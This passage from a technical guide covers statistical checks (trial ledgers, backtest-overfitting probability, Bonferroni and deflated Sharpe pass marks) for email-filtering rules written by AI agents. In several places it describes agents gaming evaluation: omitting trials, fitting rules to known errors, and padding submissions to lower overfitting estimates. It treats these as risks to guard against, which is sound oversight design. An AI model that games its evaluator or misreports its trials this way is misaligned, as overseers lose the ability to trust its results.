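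3. Find out where the labels come from and how long they take to become final. Leave out every case that is too recent, including those that already have a label.
4. Have people relabel a random sample of cases. Count the cases whose outcome will never be known, and calculate the score with all of them bad and then all of them good.
5. Group cases that belong to the same campaign, and group them by customer if the rule will run for new customers.
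6. Split the data by date. Remove earlier cases whose outcomes weren't final by the split date, remove later cases from campaigns that had already begun, and leave a gap.
7. If a language model writes the rule or judges the cases, check that the test period begins after the model's release.
8. Randomize everything recorded after each decision and confirm that the agent's input doesn't change.
9. Compare the share of malicious cases in the dataset with the share in current traffic, and recalculate precision if they differ.

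The agent should start its search only after these steps. If someone finds a leak later and repairs the data, the earlier scores are no longer valid, but the agent may already have used them to choose its candidates.

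## Recording every trial and estimating overfitting from the record

Once the data are clean, the designer of a gate needs to know how many times anyone has scored a candidate on them. The designer can't rely on the agent for this count, because an agent asked for its best rule may describe only that rule and its last few revisions. A complete record of trials, or trial ledger, provides the count. If the ledger also stores which cases each candidate got right, the designer can use it to check how much the trials overlap and whether the top scorer's advantage holds up on other cases.

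### What counts as a trial

Every scoring of a candidate counts as a trial, whether the result was good, bad or ignored. Suppose a security team is about to activate an email rule that went through nine versions. The full history of scoring on that mail might look like this:

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the rule and revised it eight times | 9 |
| It tried 20 other cut-offs for how suspicious a link must look | 20 |
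| Two subagents drafted five alternatives each and reported only their best | 10 |
| Developers reran the nine-version job with a new prompt, then with a new random seed | 18 |
| An analyst cancelled an earlier job after six versions | 6 |
| Last month's project scored 30 rules on the same mail | 30 |
| Total | 93 |

If every candidate had a true precision of 0.90 and the scores were independent, the chance that at least one of the 93 reached 190 out of 200 would be 53%. Counting only the nine versions gives 7%. The real figure is below 53% because rules that differ only in their cut-off mostly flag the same messages, but nobody can adjust for that overlap unless the trials are in the ledger. Trials of different cut-offs are especially easy to leave out, because one run of the software can score all 20 and print only the best.

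Some attempts don't count as trials. In his August 2026 study, Gençay left out proposals that the software had rejected as invalid, because they never received a score. His November system also rejected exact copies of earlier candidates, since scoring the same fixed strategy twice on the same data gives the same result, though rerunning an agent that behaves differently from run to run can produce a new lucky score. He still counted near-copies. He also counted the starting plan and a few earlier trials, so a search for 100 new candidates usually ended with 102 to 104 trials in the ledger.

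It is harder to decide whether to count trials from earlier projects. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, ask whether analysts who study the same data should be penalized for each other's tests, and how analysts would know that a colleague's results had influenced them. They offer no general answer. For a gate, the safer default is to count every earlier trial on the same cases, because a developer who knows which rules failed last month won't propose them again, and nobody can measure how much that knowledge helped.

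Jobs that target different attacks need separate trial counts as well as a total. If one job looks for fake invoices and another for fake parcel notices, each winning rule's score is inflated mainly by the trials in its own job. But as the number of jobs grows, the company activates more rules that don't merit it.

Even a perfect count of trials can miss some overfitting. An agent that reads all 200 messages before it writes its first rule has run no trials, but it may already have fitted the rule to those messages. Nikolopoulos (2026) makes a similar point in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* about adaptive searches, where the true number of alternatives is often implicit. The ledger should therefore also record which cases the agent has read.

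### One route to the data

Software should log every trial automatically, because people forget trials and agents omit them. In Gençay's August system, every strategy the agent built passed through the same evaluation software, which recorded the result. Gençay calls this ledger "complete by construction".

An email gate can work the same way if a separate service holds the labelled mail and does all the scoring:

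1. The agent submits a rule. The service stores the full text and assigns a trial number.
2. The service checks that the rule is valid and isn't an exact copy of an earlier one.
3. It runs the rule over the mail and stores every message flagged.
4. Only then does it send the agent whatever feedback the designer allows.

Each ledger entry exists before the agent sees a result, so crashed and cancelled jobs are still recorded. Subagents and developers have to use the same service, because a developer with a private copy of the labelled mail, or an agent with direct access to the files, can run any number of trials without recording them. The agent also mustn't be able to edit or delete entries.

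One ledger has to cover all runs, because a search is cheap to repeat. A search of a hundred candidates cost Gençay about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, so someone who dislikes the result can easily pay for ten more.

Each entry should contain the following:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Trial number, time, job, project, and the person or agent who requested the score | Counting trials by job, team or dataset |
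| Full text of the candidate, including prompts and cut-offs | Running it again on later mail |
| Model version and random seed | Telling a rerun from a new candidate |
| The earlier candidate it revises, if any | Following a line of revisions |
| Version of the dataset and of the scoring software | Finding the scores that a later repair makes invalid |
| Every flagged message, with its date and label | Measuring overlap and estimating overfitting |
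| What the agent saw afterwards: pass or fail, a score, or individual errors | Judging how much it could learn from the trial |
| Outcome, including errors, time-outs and cancellations | Keeping failures in the count |

Designers are more likely to leave out the list of flagged messages than any other field, because the gate needs only the score. Two rules that both score 0.93 may flag the same messages or entirely different ones, and the scores alone can't show which.

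A ledger also lets an outsider check the gate's calculations. For the November study, Gençay wrote a program that recalculates every decision from the recorded scores and requires an exact match with the live system's decisions. All 53 audited searches matched. Such a check would expose a changed score or a decision that broke the rules, but it can't reveal a trial that someone ran outside the system.

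### How many independent trials a ledger holds

The effective number of trials is the number of independent ones that would give luck as much scope as the actual, overlapping ones. A common estimate is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of trials and ρ is the average correlation between the scores of two trials. If the trials are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula gives N. If they are all identical, ρ is 1 and it gives 1.

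Suppose a ledger has 100 trials, ten copies of each of ten independent rules. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 450 are pairs of copies with a correlation of 1, and the rest have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.091, and the formula gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.091) = 10, the correct number of independent rules.

For email rules, we can estimate the correlations from the lists of flagged messages. If two rules have the same true precision and flag n₁ and n₂ messages, including s messages that both flag, their scores have a correlation of about s / √(n₁n₂).

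The formula is much less accurate when the overlap is spread evenly. In the earlier example, 100 rules share 150 of their 200 messages, so every pair has a correlation of 0.75. If each rule has a true precision of 0.90, the formula gives an effective number of 1.3. But the average best score is about what four independent rules would produce, and the chance that at least one rule wrongly passes is 7.8%, about the same as for ten independent rules. A designer who relied on the 1.3 would expect a false pass in only about 1% of searches.

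The error arises because the formula gives the number of independent scores whose average would be as noisy as the average of the overlapping ones, while a gate depends on the highest score. Nikolopoulos uses a related formula that replaces ρ with the average squared correlation, and warns that it doesn't describe the maximum for every pattern of overlap. For these 100 rules, the related formula gives 1.8, which is hardly better.

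No single effective number of trials could be right for every gate. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled* (Halle, Djurovic and colleagues, 2016) studies the same kind of estimate in genetics, where researchers test hundreds of thousands of overlapping genetic markers for links to a disease. It shows that the effective number depends on how strict each test is and on the overall error rate the researcher will accept. The popular estimates it reviews ignore this, and corrections based on them don't, in general, keep the chance of any false positive at the intended level.

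Different measures also give different counts for the same search. The figure of six to eight independent candidates per hundred in Gençay's November study is an effective rank, which splits the candidates' returns into uncorrelated patterns and measures how many carry most of the variation. For the same searches, the formula with ρ gave 10 to 32, and a third measure gave 22 to 44 distinct hypotheses.

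Gençay's pass mark nevertheless uses the full count, mainly because an agent could manipulate the effective number. If it submitted many near-copies of old candidates, the average correlation would rise, which would lower the effective number and the pass mark with it. With the full count, every extra copy raises that part of the calculation. Gençay therefore calculates the effective number only after the search is over and reports it next to the result.

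Using the full count makes the gate stricter than the overlap alone would justify. The effective number would have lowered the pass mark by 0.19 to 0.36 in annualized Sharpe ratio. Gençay accepts the stricter mark, but his study included no strategy with a known real edge, so we can't tell from it how many good candidates that mark would reject. For a gate that lets a rule quarantine mail by itself, rejecting a good rule usually just leads to human review, so the full count is the better default.

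### The probability of backtest overfitting

The number of trials indicates how much opportunity the search had to find a high score by luck. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the candidate ranked best on the data used for selection falls below the median on other data (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*).

They estimate it with a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

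1. Put the results in a grid with one column per candidate and one row per day or other period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of time blocks of equal length.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 choices and 16 blocks give 12,870 (the paper misprints this as 12,780).
4. For each choice, find the candidate with the best score on the chosen half.
5. Rank all N candidates on the other half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and note the winner's rank.
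6. Divide that rank by N + 1. The PBO is the share of splits in which the result is one half or less, which means the winner ranked at or below the median.

Each half is used once for choosing and once for testing. If past scores contain no information about which candidate is better, the winner should rank below the median in testing about half the time, so the PBO will tend to be around 0.5. A value near 0 means that the candidates rank in roughly the same order in every half. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection with a PBO above 0.05.

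They tested the procedure on their 8,800 combinations of monthly trading settings. On purely random prices, the PBO was 55%. When they planted a real monthly pattern in the prices, it fell to 13%. The procedure distinguished the two cases, although the second would still have failed the 5% rule.

Using the PBO for precision takes a few changes, because precision is a ratio with a different denominator for every rule:

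- Each cell of the grid holds two counts, the correct flags and the false ones. Add up the counts across the blocks in a half before dividing. Averaging the blocks' precisions would give a week with one flagged message as much weight as a week with fifty.
- Set a minimum number of flags per half, and leave a rule out of any split where it falls short in either half. Otherwise narrow rules will win by luck and then drop.
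- Use the same selection method as the agent, including its way of breaking ties.
- Keep each attack campaign inside one block, as in any other split of the data.

### Three rules over four weeks

Suppose an agent has written three rules, and the ledger covers four weeks of mail. Each cell shows the number of correct flags out of all flags.

| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | All weeks |
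|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 45/50 | 49/50 | 46/50 | 190/200 (0.95) |
| B | 47/50 | 47/50 | 46/50 | 47/50 | 187/200 (0.935) |
| C | 36/40 | 10/10 | 28/30 | 19/20 | 93/100 (0.93) |

Rule A has the highest precision and narrowly passes a gate at 0.95. A split includes only rules with at least 40 flags in each half. Rule C flagged only 30 messages in weeks 2 and 4 combined, so it is left out of the two splits that put those weeks in one half and weeks 1 and 3 in the other.

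| Weeks used to choose | Winner and its precision | Precision in the other two weeks | Winner's position there | At or below the median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 0.95 | A 0.95, C 0.94, B 0.93 | First of three | No |
| 3 and 4 | A, 0.95 | A 0.95, B 0.94, C 0.92 | First of three | No |
| 1 and 3 | A, 0.99 | B 0.94, A 0.91 | Second of two | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | B, 0.94 | A 0.99, B 0.93 | Second of two | Yes |
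| 1 and 4 | A, 0.96 | C 0.95, A 0.94, B 0.93 | Second of three | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | C, 0.95 | A 0.96, B 0.94, C 0.92 | Third of three | Yes |

The winner ranks at or below the median in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 4/6, or 0.67. Without the minimum, rule C would have won on weeks 2 and 4 with a precision of 0.97, then come last on weeks 1 and 3.

With so few rules, a PBO of 0.67 means little. The middle rule of three counts as being at the median, so a winner picked at random would rank at or below the median two times in three. With two rules, it would do so half the time. Random selection would therefore give an average PBO of 0.61 in this example. Bailey and colleagues recommend using far more than ten candidates to distinguish PBO values near 0.1.

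The winner's precision, from the same table, is more useful to a gate. It averaged 0.957 in the weeks used to choose the winner and 0.933 in the other two, a fall of 2.4 points. In four of the six splits, it was below 0.95 in the other two weeks. The fall is probably larger here than in the real selection, because each half has only half the data, which makes the scores noisier. Bailey and colleagues recommend reporting similar figures for trading strategies, including how often the winner goes on to lose money.

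### Keeping a rank while losing the edge

The PBO concerns a candidate's rank among the others. A gate sets a standard that doesn't depend on the others, so a low PBO can accompany a poor result. Gençay calculated the PBO for four of his August searches from the selection period alone:

| Search | PBO | Winner's Sharpe ratio, selection period | Winner's Sharpe ratio, held-out period |
|---|---|---|---|
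| 39 funds | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| US stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| US stocks, one proposal with varied settings | 0.11 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| US stocks, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.18 |

In the search on funds, the high PBO correctly predicted that the winner would do badly. But the largest fall, from 1.69 to 0.18, followed the lowest PBO. Most of GPT-4.1's other candidates lost money, so the winner could lose nearly all of its edge and still stay ahead of them. In the third search, the best candidate lost money in both periods but had a PBO of only 0.11.

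An email gate can have the same problem. If 99 rules have a true precision of 0.60 and one has 0.90, the best rule will rank first on both halves of almost any split of the data. The PBO will then be close to 0, even though the rule's precision is below 0.95. An agent could even lower the PBO by submitting bad rules alongside the one it favours. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding candidates that are certain to fail and against leaving out real trials, which makes the PBO too low.

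A high PBO can be harmless too. If twenty rules all have a true precision of 0.98, the rule that scores best on one half of the data will often rank low on the other half, although any of the twenty would be a good choice.

The procedure has a more serious weakness when an agent revises its rules. It treats the candidates as fixed and tests only the choice among them, but an agent that revises rules has usually seen the errors in every block. The agent described earlier reached 190 out of 200 by correcting known errors one at a time, while its true precision stayed at 0.90. Every false alarm in its last version was also in its first, so a late version will almost always win on whichever half is used for choosing and then rank near the top on the other half. The PBO will be close to 0 even though none of the improvement is real.

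For guided searches, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final candidate from each search in the grid. This stops early drafts from making later ones look good, but each search has still used all the data to produce its final candidate. A better test would repeat the entire search on each half of the data without letting the agent see the other half. Four blocks can form six different halves, so this would take six searches. At Gençay's prices for a hundred candidates, the six searches would cost about $11 with GPT-4.1 or $41 with Claude Sonnet 5.

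### Published criticisms

Koshiyama and Firoozye make two objections to the procedure. The first is that many splits choose a candidate on later blocks and test it on earlier ones, even though Bailey and colleagues present the method as respecting the order of events. In the email example, one split chooses on weeks 3 and 4 and tests on weeks 1 and 2. This does no harm if the attacks stay the same, but if attackers are adapting, the PBO can't show how quickly a rule will go out of date.

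They also object that the splits overlap heavily, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 12,870 splits keep the estimation error below 0.01. This would be true if the splits were independent, but they all rearrange the same 16 blocks. In simulations, the average PBO over 1,000 artificial datasets was typically about two percentage points from the theoretical value. A company with a single dataset can't average this way, so its estimate may be much further off.

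*A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (2021) identifies two situations in which the procedure is biased. One is when all the candidates have nearly the same score over the whole period. A candidate that did better than the rest in one half must then have done worse in the other, so the winner of one half tends to come last in the other. For example, in one of their own tests, Bailey and colleagues adjusted 100 random series so that each had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full period, and the PBO came out close to 1. For unadjusted random series, the PBO would average about 0.5.

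This can easily happen at an email gate. If an agent stops revising as soon as a rule reaches 190 out of 200, every finished rule has exactly ten false alarms. Including only final candidates, as advised, would then fill the grid with rules that have the same total, and the PBO would be near 1 however good the rules were. Giving every job a fixed number of revisions avoids this.

The opposite bias appears when one candidate performs far better than the rest. The paper tested 200 trading rules on the S&P 500 and raised the returns of the best one by 19 percentage points a year. Of the methods compared, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation gave the most optimistic forecast for that rule. A candidate that was lucky throughout the period will lead in most halves of it, so rearranging the same data cannot reveal the luck. Without the added returns, the best rule earned over 21% a year during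 the selection period, with a PBO of 0.32, but its mean return over the next 1,000 trading days was −5.2%.

Bailey and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to either paper. In their original paper, they concede that the blocks may suit some strategies poorly, especially when results are strongly correlated over time. They also warn against using the PBO to guide a search. An agent that could see the PBO would learn to produce sets of candidates that score well on it, so the PBO should be calculated after the search has ended, where the agent cannot access it.

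## Setting a pass mark that allows for the search

The gate in the running example passes any rule that gets at least 190 of 200 messages right. Even without a search, this is a weak test of whether a rule's true precision is 0.95, because a rule with a true precision of 0.94 passes about a third of the time. A better pass mark has to allow for the noise in one score and for the number of candidates that could have passed by luck.

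### Exact tests divided by the number of trials

The simplest correction is to calculate the p-value, which is the probability that a rule with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would do at least as well as this one did. If a rule flagged 200 messages and 4 were false alarms, the binomial distribution gives a p-value of 0.026. With 5 false alarms, it is 0.062. A designer who accepts a 5% risk of passing a rule whose true precision isn't above 0.95 can therefore allow at most 4 false alarms, a pass mark of 0.98.

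That mark is right for a single rule chosen before anyone saw its score. For the best of N rules, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by N and requires each rule to pass at that stricter level. The chance that at least one undeserving rule passes can't exceed the sum of the undeserving rules' individual chances of passing, so it stays at or below 5% however much the rules overlap.

| Candidates | Risk allowed for each | False flags allowed in 200 | Pass mark | Flags needed if none is false |
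|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 | 0.98 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.99 | 104 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1 | 0.995 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0 | 1.00 | 194 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | No score passes | – | 238 |

The last column grows slowly because each additional flawless flag multiplies the p-value by 0.95. Testing 10,000 candidates instead of one requires only 179 more flawless flags. More data also brings the pass marks closer to the standard. With 1,000 flags per rule, the mark is 0.962 for one candidate and 0.972 for the best of 100.

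By the same calculation, a perfect score on a few messages is weak evidence of high precision. ADÉ's preset threshold is 99%. One untouched rule would need 299 flags with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that its precision exceeds 99%, and a rule chosen from nine versions would need 517. The median rule in Sublime Security's benchmark flagged 35 messages.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to the settings of machine-learning models. It proves that if several settings pass, the designer can use the same data to choose among them, for example by picking the one that catches the most attacks. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

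They also describe a way to avoid dividing the 5% when the candidates have a natural order. The designer fixes the order before seeing the data, tests each candidate at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Suppose an agent tries 20 cut-offs for how suspicious a link must look, from strictest to loosest:

| Cut-off | Messages flagged | False flags | Allowed in fixed order | Allowed with Bonferroni for 20 |
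|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 100 | 0 | 1 | No score passes |
| Second | 150 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 200 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 250 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Testing in order approves the first three cut-offs, while Bonferroni approves none. But one early failure blocks every later cut-off. If the strictest cut-off had flagged only 40 messages, it couldn't have passed even with a perfect score, and testing would have ended there.

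A designer can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as the shares are fixed in advance. A designer who trusts first drafts more than revisions could give half to the agent's first draft and split the rest among 99 revisions, which would allow the first draft 3 false flags in 200 and each revision none.

All these tests assume independent cases, so each attack campaign should count as one case. They also assume that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the data. If an agent learns only whether each version beat the previous best, the designer can use the earlier count of about 2^k possible candidates after k trials. After 100 trials, a rule would then need 1,410 flags with no errors.

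If the agent reads individual errors, no correction based on the number of trials is safe. The agent described earlier, which fixed one known error per revision without improving its rule, would get 198 cases right after 18 revisions. The Bonferroni pass mark for 19 trials allows 2 false flags, so the rule would pass.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Trading strategies don't have a simple count of right and wrong, so finance uses a correction based on the expected maximum. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The formula is

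DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR² / 4) )

with

SR₀ = √V × K(N)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SR | The selected strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, usually per day and not annualized |
| SR₀ | The Sharpe ratio that luck alone should give the best of the trials |
| V | The variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials |
| N | The number of trials |
| K(N) | The expected-maximum factor from earlier, such as 2.53 for 100 trials |
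| T | The number of returns in the backtest |
| γ₃ | Skewness, which is 0 for symmetric returns and negative if large losses are more extreme than large gains |
| γ₄ | Kurtosis, which is 3 for normal returns and higher if extreme returns are common |
| Φ | The function that turns a number of standard errors into a probability |

The numerator measures how far the strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeded the luck benchmark, and the rest of the formula converts that difference into standard errors. In Gençay's August study, GPT-4.1's best strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.69 against a benchmark of 1.21. Dividing both by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days, gives daily values of 0.106 and 0.076. Over about 1,260 days, the difference is 1.07 standard errors if returns are normally distributed, and Φ(1.07) is 0.86, which matches the reported figure. To reach 0.95, the strategy would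 have needed an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 1.95.

Negative skewness and high kurtosis lower the result because rare large losses make a Sharpe ratio less certain. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, the same strategy would have scored 0.83 instead of 0.86.

When a test is short and follows many trials, the benchmark can be too high for any strategy to meet. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested strategies over 139 days after 545 recorded trials. The benchmark was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far higher than any strategy in the study achieved. Most of the trials had been scored by measures other than the Sharpe ratio, so the study couldn't calculate V from them and used the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead. This is a reasonable fallback for any ledger that mixes measures.

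A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio equaled the benchmark would do this well only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of being good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors, though it still recommends the measure.

The test is also stricter than you would expect from the 0.95. To pass, the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill must score 2.53 + 1.64 = 4.17 standard errors above zero, which happens in about 0.15% of searches. A Bonferroni correction would set the mark at 3.29 standard errors and pass up to 5% of these searches.

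### Translating the benchmark to precision

A trading strategy without skill has a Sharpe ratio of zero, but an email rule without any special merit still has some precision. The equivalent benchmark therefore starts from the average of the ledger:

m + s × K(N)

where m is the mean precision of all recorded candidates and s is its standard deviation. In the running example this is the 0.954 calculated earlier, so a rule would need 191 correct flags instead of 190.

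Requiring one extra message helps only a little, because the benchmark is the average best score and lucky searches will often exceed it. With 100 independent rules at 0.90, at least one reaches 191 in about 30% of searches. Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 adds 1.64 standard errors to the benchmark, which raises the pass mark to 0.989.

Beating the luck benchmark also doesn't show that a rule meets the gate's own standard. If the candidates averaged 0.70, the benchmark would be only 0.78. A rule that beats it is probably better than average, but a separate test still has to show that its precision exceeds 0.95.

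The translation has three further weaknesses, all of which come from how precision behaves.

**Rules flag different numbers of messages.** Suppose 50 broad rules flag 200 messages each and 50 narrow rules flag 50 each, all with a true precision of 0.90. Measured precision across all 100 rules then has a standard deviation of 0.034, which puts the benchmark at 0.985. At least one narrow rule exceeds the benchmark by luck in 23% of searches, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 for the broad rules. Dividing each rule's lead over the average by its own standard error makes the comparison fairer.

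If some rules really are better than others, s includes those differences as well as noise, and the formula sets the mark too high. For example, if 90 rules have a true precision of 0.90 and ten have 0.96, the benchmark rises from 0.954 to 0.975. Using the binomial standard error √(m(1 − m)/n) in place of s avoids this.

**Precision can't exceed 1.** With only 20 flags per rule, the formula again gives an impossible value, a benchmark of 1.07 for 100 rules.

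The exact binomial test has none of these problems and tests the rule against the gate's own standard, so it is the better choice for a precision gate. The deflated Sharpe ratio is more useful for scores that are averages of varying amounts, such as profit or cost per case.

### Resampling whole weeks

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible pattern of overlap, so it is stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar. A resampling test instead estimates the overlap from the data.

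White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced such a test for forecasting models and trading strategies. It tests the hypothesis that even the best candidate is no better than a benchmark. For an email gate, the benchmark is a precision of 0.95:

1. Divide the old mail into weeks, and list each rule's correct and false flags in every week.
2. Calculate how far each rule's precision over the whole period lies above 0.95, and note the largest margin.
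3. Draw weeks at random until there are as many as in the original period. The same week can come up more than once, and every rule gets the same weeks.
4. Recalculate each rule's precision on the drawn weeks, subtract its original precision, and note the largest difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference was at least as big as the margin in step 2.

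The subtraction in step 4 removes each rule's actual performance and leaves the noise, as if every rule had a true precision of exactly 0.95. Because all the rules use the same weeks, the scores of two rules that flag the same messages rise and fall together, so the pair counts as little more than one rule in the test.

Drawing whole weeks instead of single messages keeps most campaigns together. White's main version uses blocks of random length, which avoids fixed boundaries. If campaigns often last longer than a week, the blocks should be longer.

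The gain over Bonferroni is moderate. For 100 rules that share three quarters of their messages, the 5% mark is about 2.7 standard errors above the benchmark, compared with 3.3 under Bonferroni. With 1,000 flags per rule, the difference lowers the pass mark by about 0.4 percentage points.

Later versions improve on White's test in two ways. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) reports that Hansen's test reduces the influence of candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark. White's test treats those candidates as if they had exactly matched the benchmark, so a batch of poor but noisy rules can raise the pass mark for a good one. Hansen's test also divides each margin by its standard error, which stops narrow rules from dominating the result.

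White's and Hansen's tests only check whether the apparent winner beats the benchmark, but Romano and Wolf's procedure can approve several candidates. It sets a mark for the full list, approves every candidate above it, then calculates a lower mark for the rest. It repeats this until no more candidates pass. The chance of approving even one candidate that doesn't beat the benchmark stays at about 5%.

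These tests need the ledger's full list of flagged messages for every trial, including trials run by other people who searched the same data. They also assume a fixed list of candidates, so they can't correct for an agent that read the errors.

Small samples are a bigger problem for precision than for returns. Four weeks can be resampled in only 35 different combinations, which is too few to describe the noise. A rule with no false flags gets perfect precision in every draw, so its estimated uncertainty is zero even if it flagged only four messages. Exact binomial tests are safer until most rules have at least a few dozen false flags or the designer has set a high minimum number of flags.

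### Estimating the winner's true precision

A pass mark gives a yes or a no, but a company may also want to know how precise the selected rule is likely to be. Shrinkage answers this with the kind of adjustment that Možina and colleagues made, which pulls noisy scores towards the average:

estimate = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the rules' true precision and SE is the standard error of one score. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality.

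Suppose the ledger's mean is 0.90, the true spread is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.021. The fraction is then about two thirds, so a rule that scored 0.95 has an estimated precision of 0.90 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.93. The true spread has to be estimated from the scores in the ledger. If their standard deviation is 0.037, the estimate is √(0.037² − 0.021²), or about 0.03.

The same assumptions give the chance that the rule meets the standard. If true precision follows a beta distribution, which is like a bell curve confined between 0 and 1, a rule that got 190 of 200 right has about a 12% chance of a true precision above 0.95. Even a rule that got all 200 right would have only about a 93% chance, because rules with true precision above 0.95 are rare among the agent's candidates.

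The formula doesn't include the number of trials, but a designer still needs the complete ledger, because leaving out the failures would make the average too high. The method also assumes that the winner comes from the same population as the others. The estimate will be too low if the agent's later rules are much better than its first attempts, since the average includes both, and too high if the later rules have been fitted to known errors. Comparing the winner with rules of similar breadth, written at a similar stage, reduces the first problem but not the second.

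Harvey (2013) describes a related method for trading that calculates how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio (the "haircut") after multiple tests.

*Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) describes a method that measures how surprising the winning strategy's score is among scores high enough to have come first. It can produce a confidence interval as well as a test. A simplified version for two independent email rules shows why the runner-up's score matters. Suppose the winner has 4 false flags in 200 and the runner-up has 5, so the winner needed 5 or fewer to lead or tie. If a rule with a true precision of 0.95 has at most 5 false flags, there is a 42% chance that it has at most 4, so the winner's score is weak evidence that its true precision is above 0.95. If the runner-up had 10 false flags, that chance would be 4.5%.

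### Admitting many rules at once

A customer with many missed attacks may have hundreds of rules waiting for approval. Keeping the chance of approving even one bad rule at 5% would then block many good ones. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of approved rules that don't deserve approval.

*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) explains when each standard fits. Someone who will use only the best strategy should limit the chance of any false positive, because they will have no other strategies to offset a wrong choice. If they are approving a large batch instead, they can tolerate a few mistakes among many good choices.

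The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the rules by p-value, from smallest to largest, then finds the last rule whose p-value is no larger than 5% times the rule's position in the list, divided by the number of rules. It approves that rule and every rule before it.

Suppose 20 separate jobs each produce one unrevised rule, and each rule flags 200 messages. Twelve of the rules have 6 or more false flags, and the table shows the other eight.

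| Position | False flags | p-value | Limit for this position | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.0150 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.0175 | No |
| 8 | 5 | 0.062 | 0.0200 | No |

The procedure approves five rules. Bonferroni would approve three, and testing each rule at 5% without a correction would approve seven.

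The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, and under some common kinds of positive dependence. It applies to the average over many batches, so any one batch could still contain several bad rules. It also counts a rule with a true precision of 0.94 the same as one with 0.60, although the second would do far more damage.

If a job tried many versions of its rule, its p-value must be corrected for that search before it enters the table. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of a rule selected from nine versions by nine. In *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove that the false discovery rate can't be calculated from in-sample results alone when those results come from a search and only the selected ones are reported. They make this argument against studies that used published test statistics to conclude that most published predictors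 of stock returns are real. An email gate therefore needs the ledger as well as the selected rules' scores.

The 5% is also a choice. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey, 2020) sets one hurdle for a chosen false discovery rate and another for an acceptable ratio of missed discoveries to false ones. The second suits a gate where wrongly rejecting a rule does much less harm than wrongly activating it.

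### A pass mark that moves during the search

The corrections so far apply after the search has finished. In his November study, Gençay recalculated the pass mark after every trial, using the luck benchmark from the deflated Sharpe ratio:

mark = √V × K(N)

V and N come from the trials recorded so far. A new candidate becomes the search's choice only if it beats both the previous best and the current mark. When the search ends, the system checks its choice against the final mark and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the choice fails. In this study, "certified" means that a strategy beat the mark in the selection period, not that it succeeded on held-out data as in the August study.

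The study covered 53 searches, 37 with a gate and 16 without. Most had about 100 candidates. Gençay fixed the settings and the main comparisons before the runs, and judged every search by the held-out Sharpe ratio of the strategy it chose. If a gated search certified nothing, he tested the last strategy that had passed when it was first scored, or the starting plan if none had.

| Data and model | Searches without a gate | Median held-out Sharpe ratio | Searches with a gate | Median held-out Sharpe ratio | Certified |
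|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks, GPT-4.1 | 5 | −0.22 | 5 | −0.04 | 1 |
| US stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 39 funds, GPT-4.1 | 3 | −0.13 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| US stocks with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.77 | 0 |

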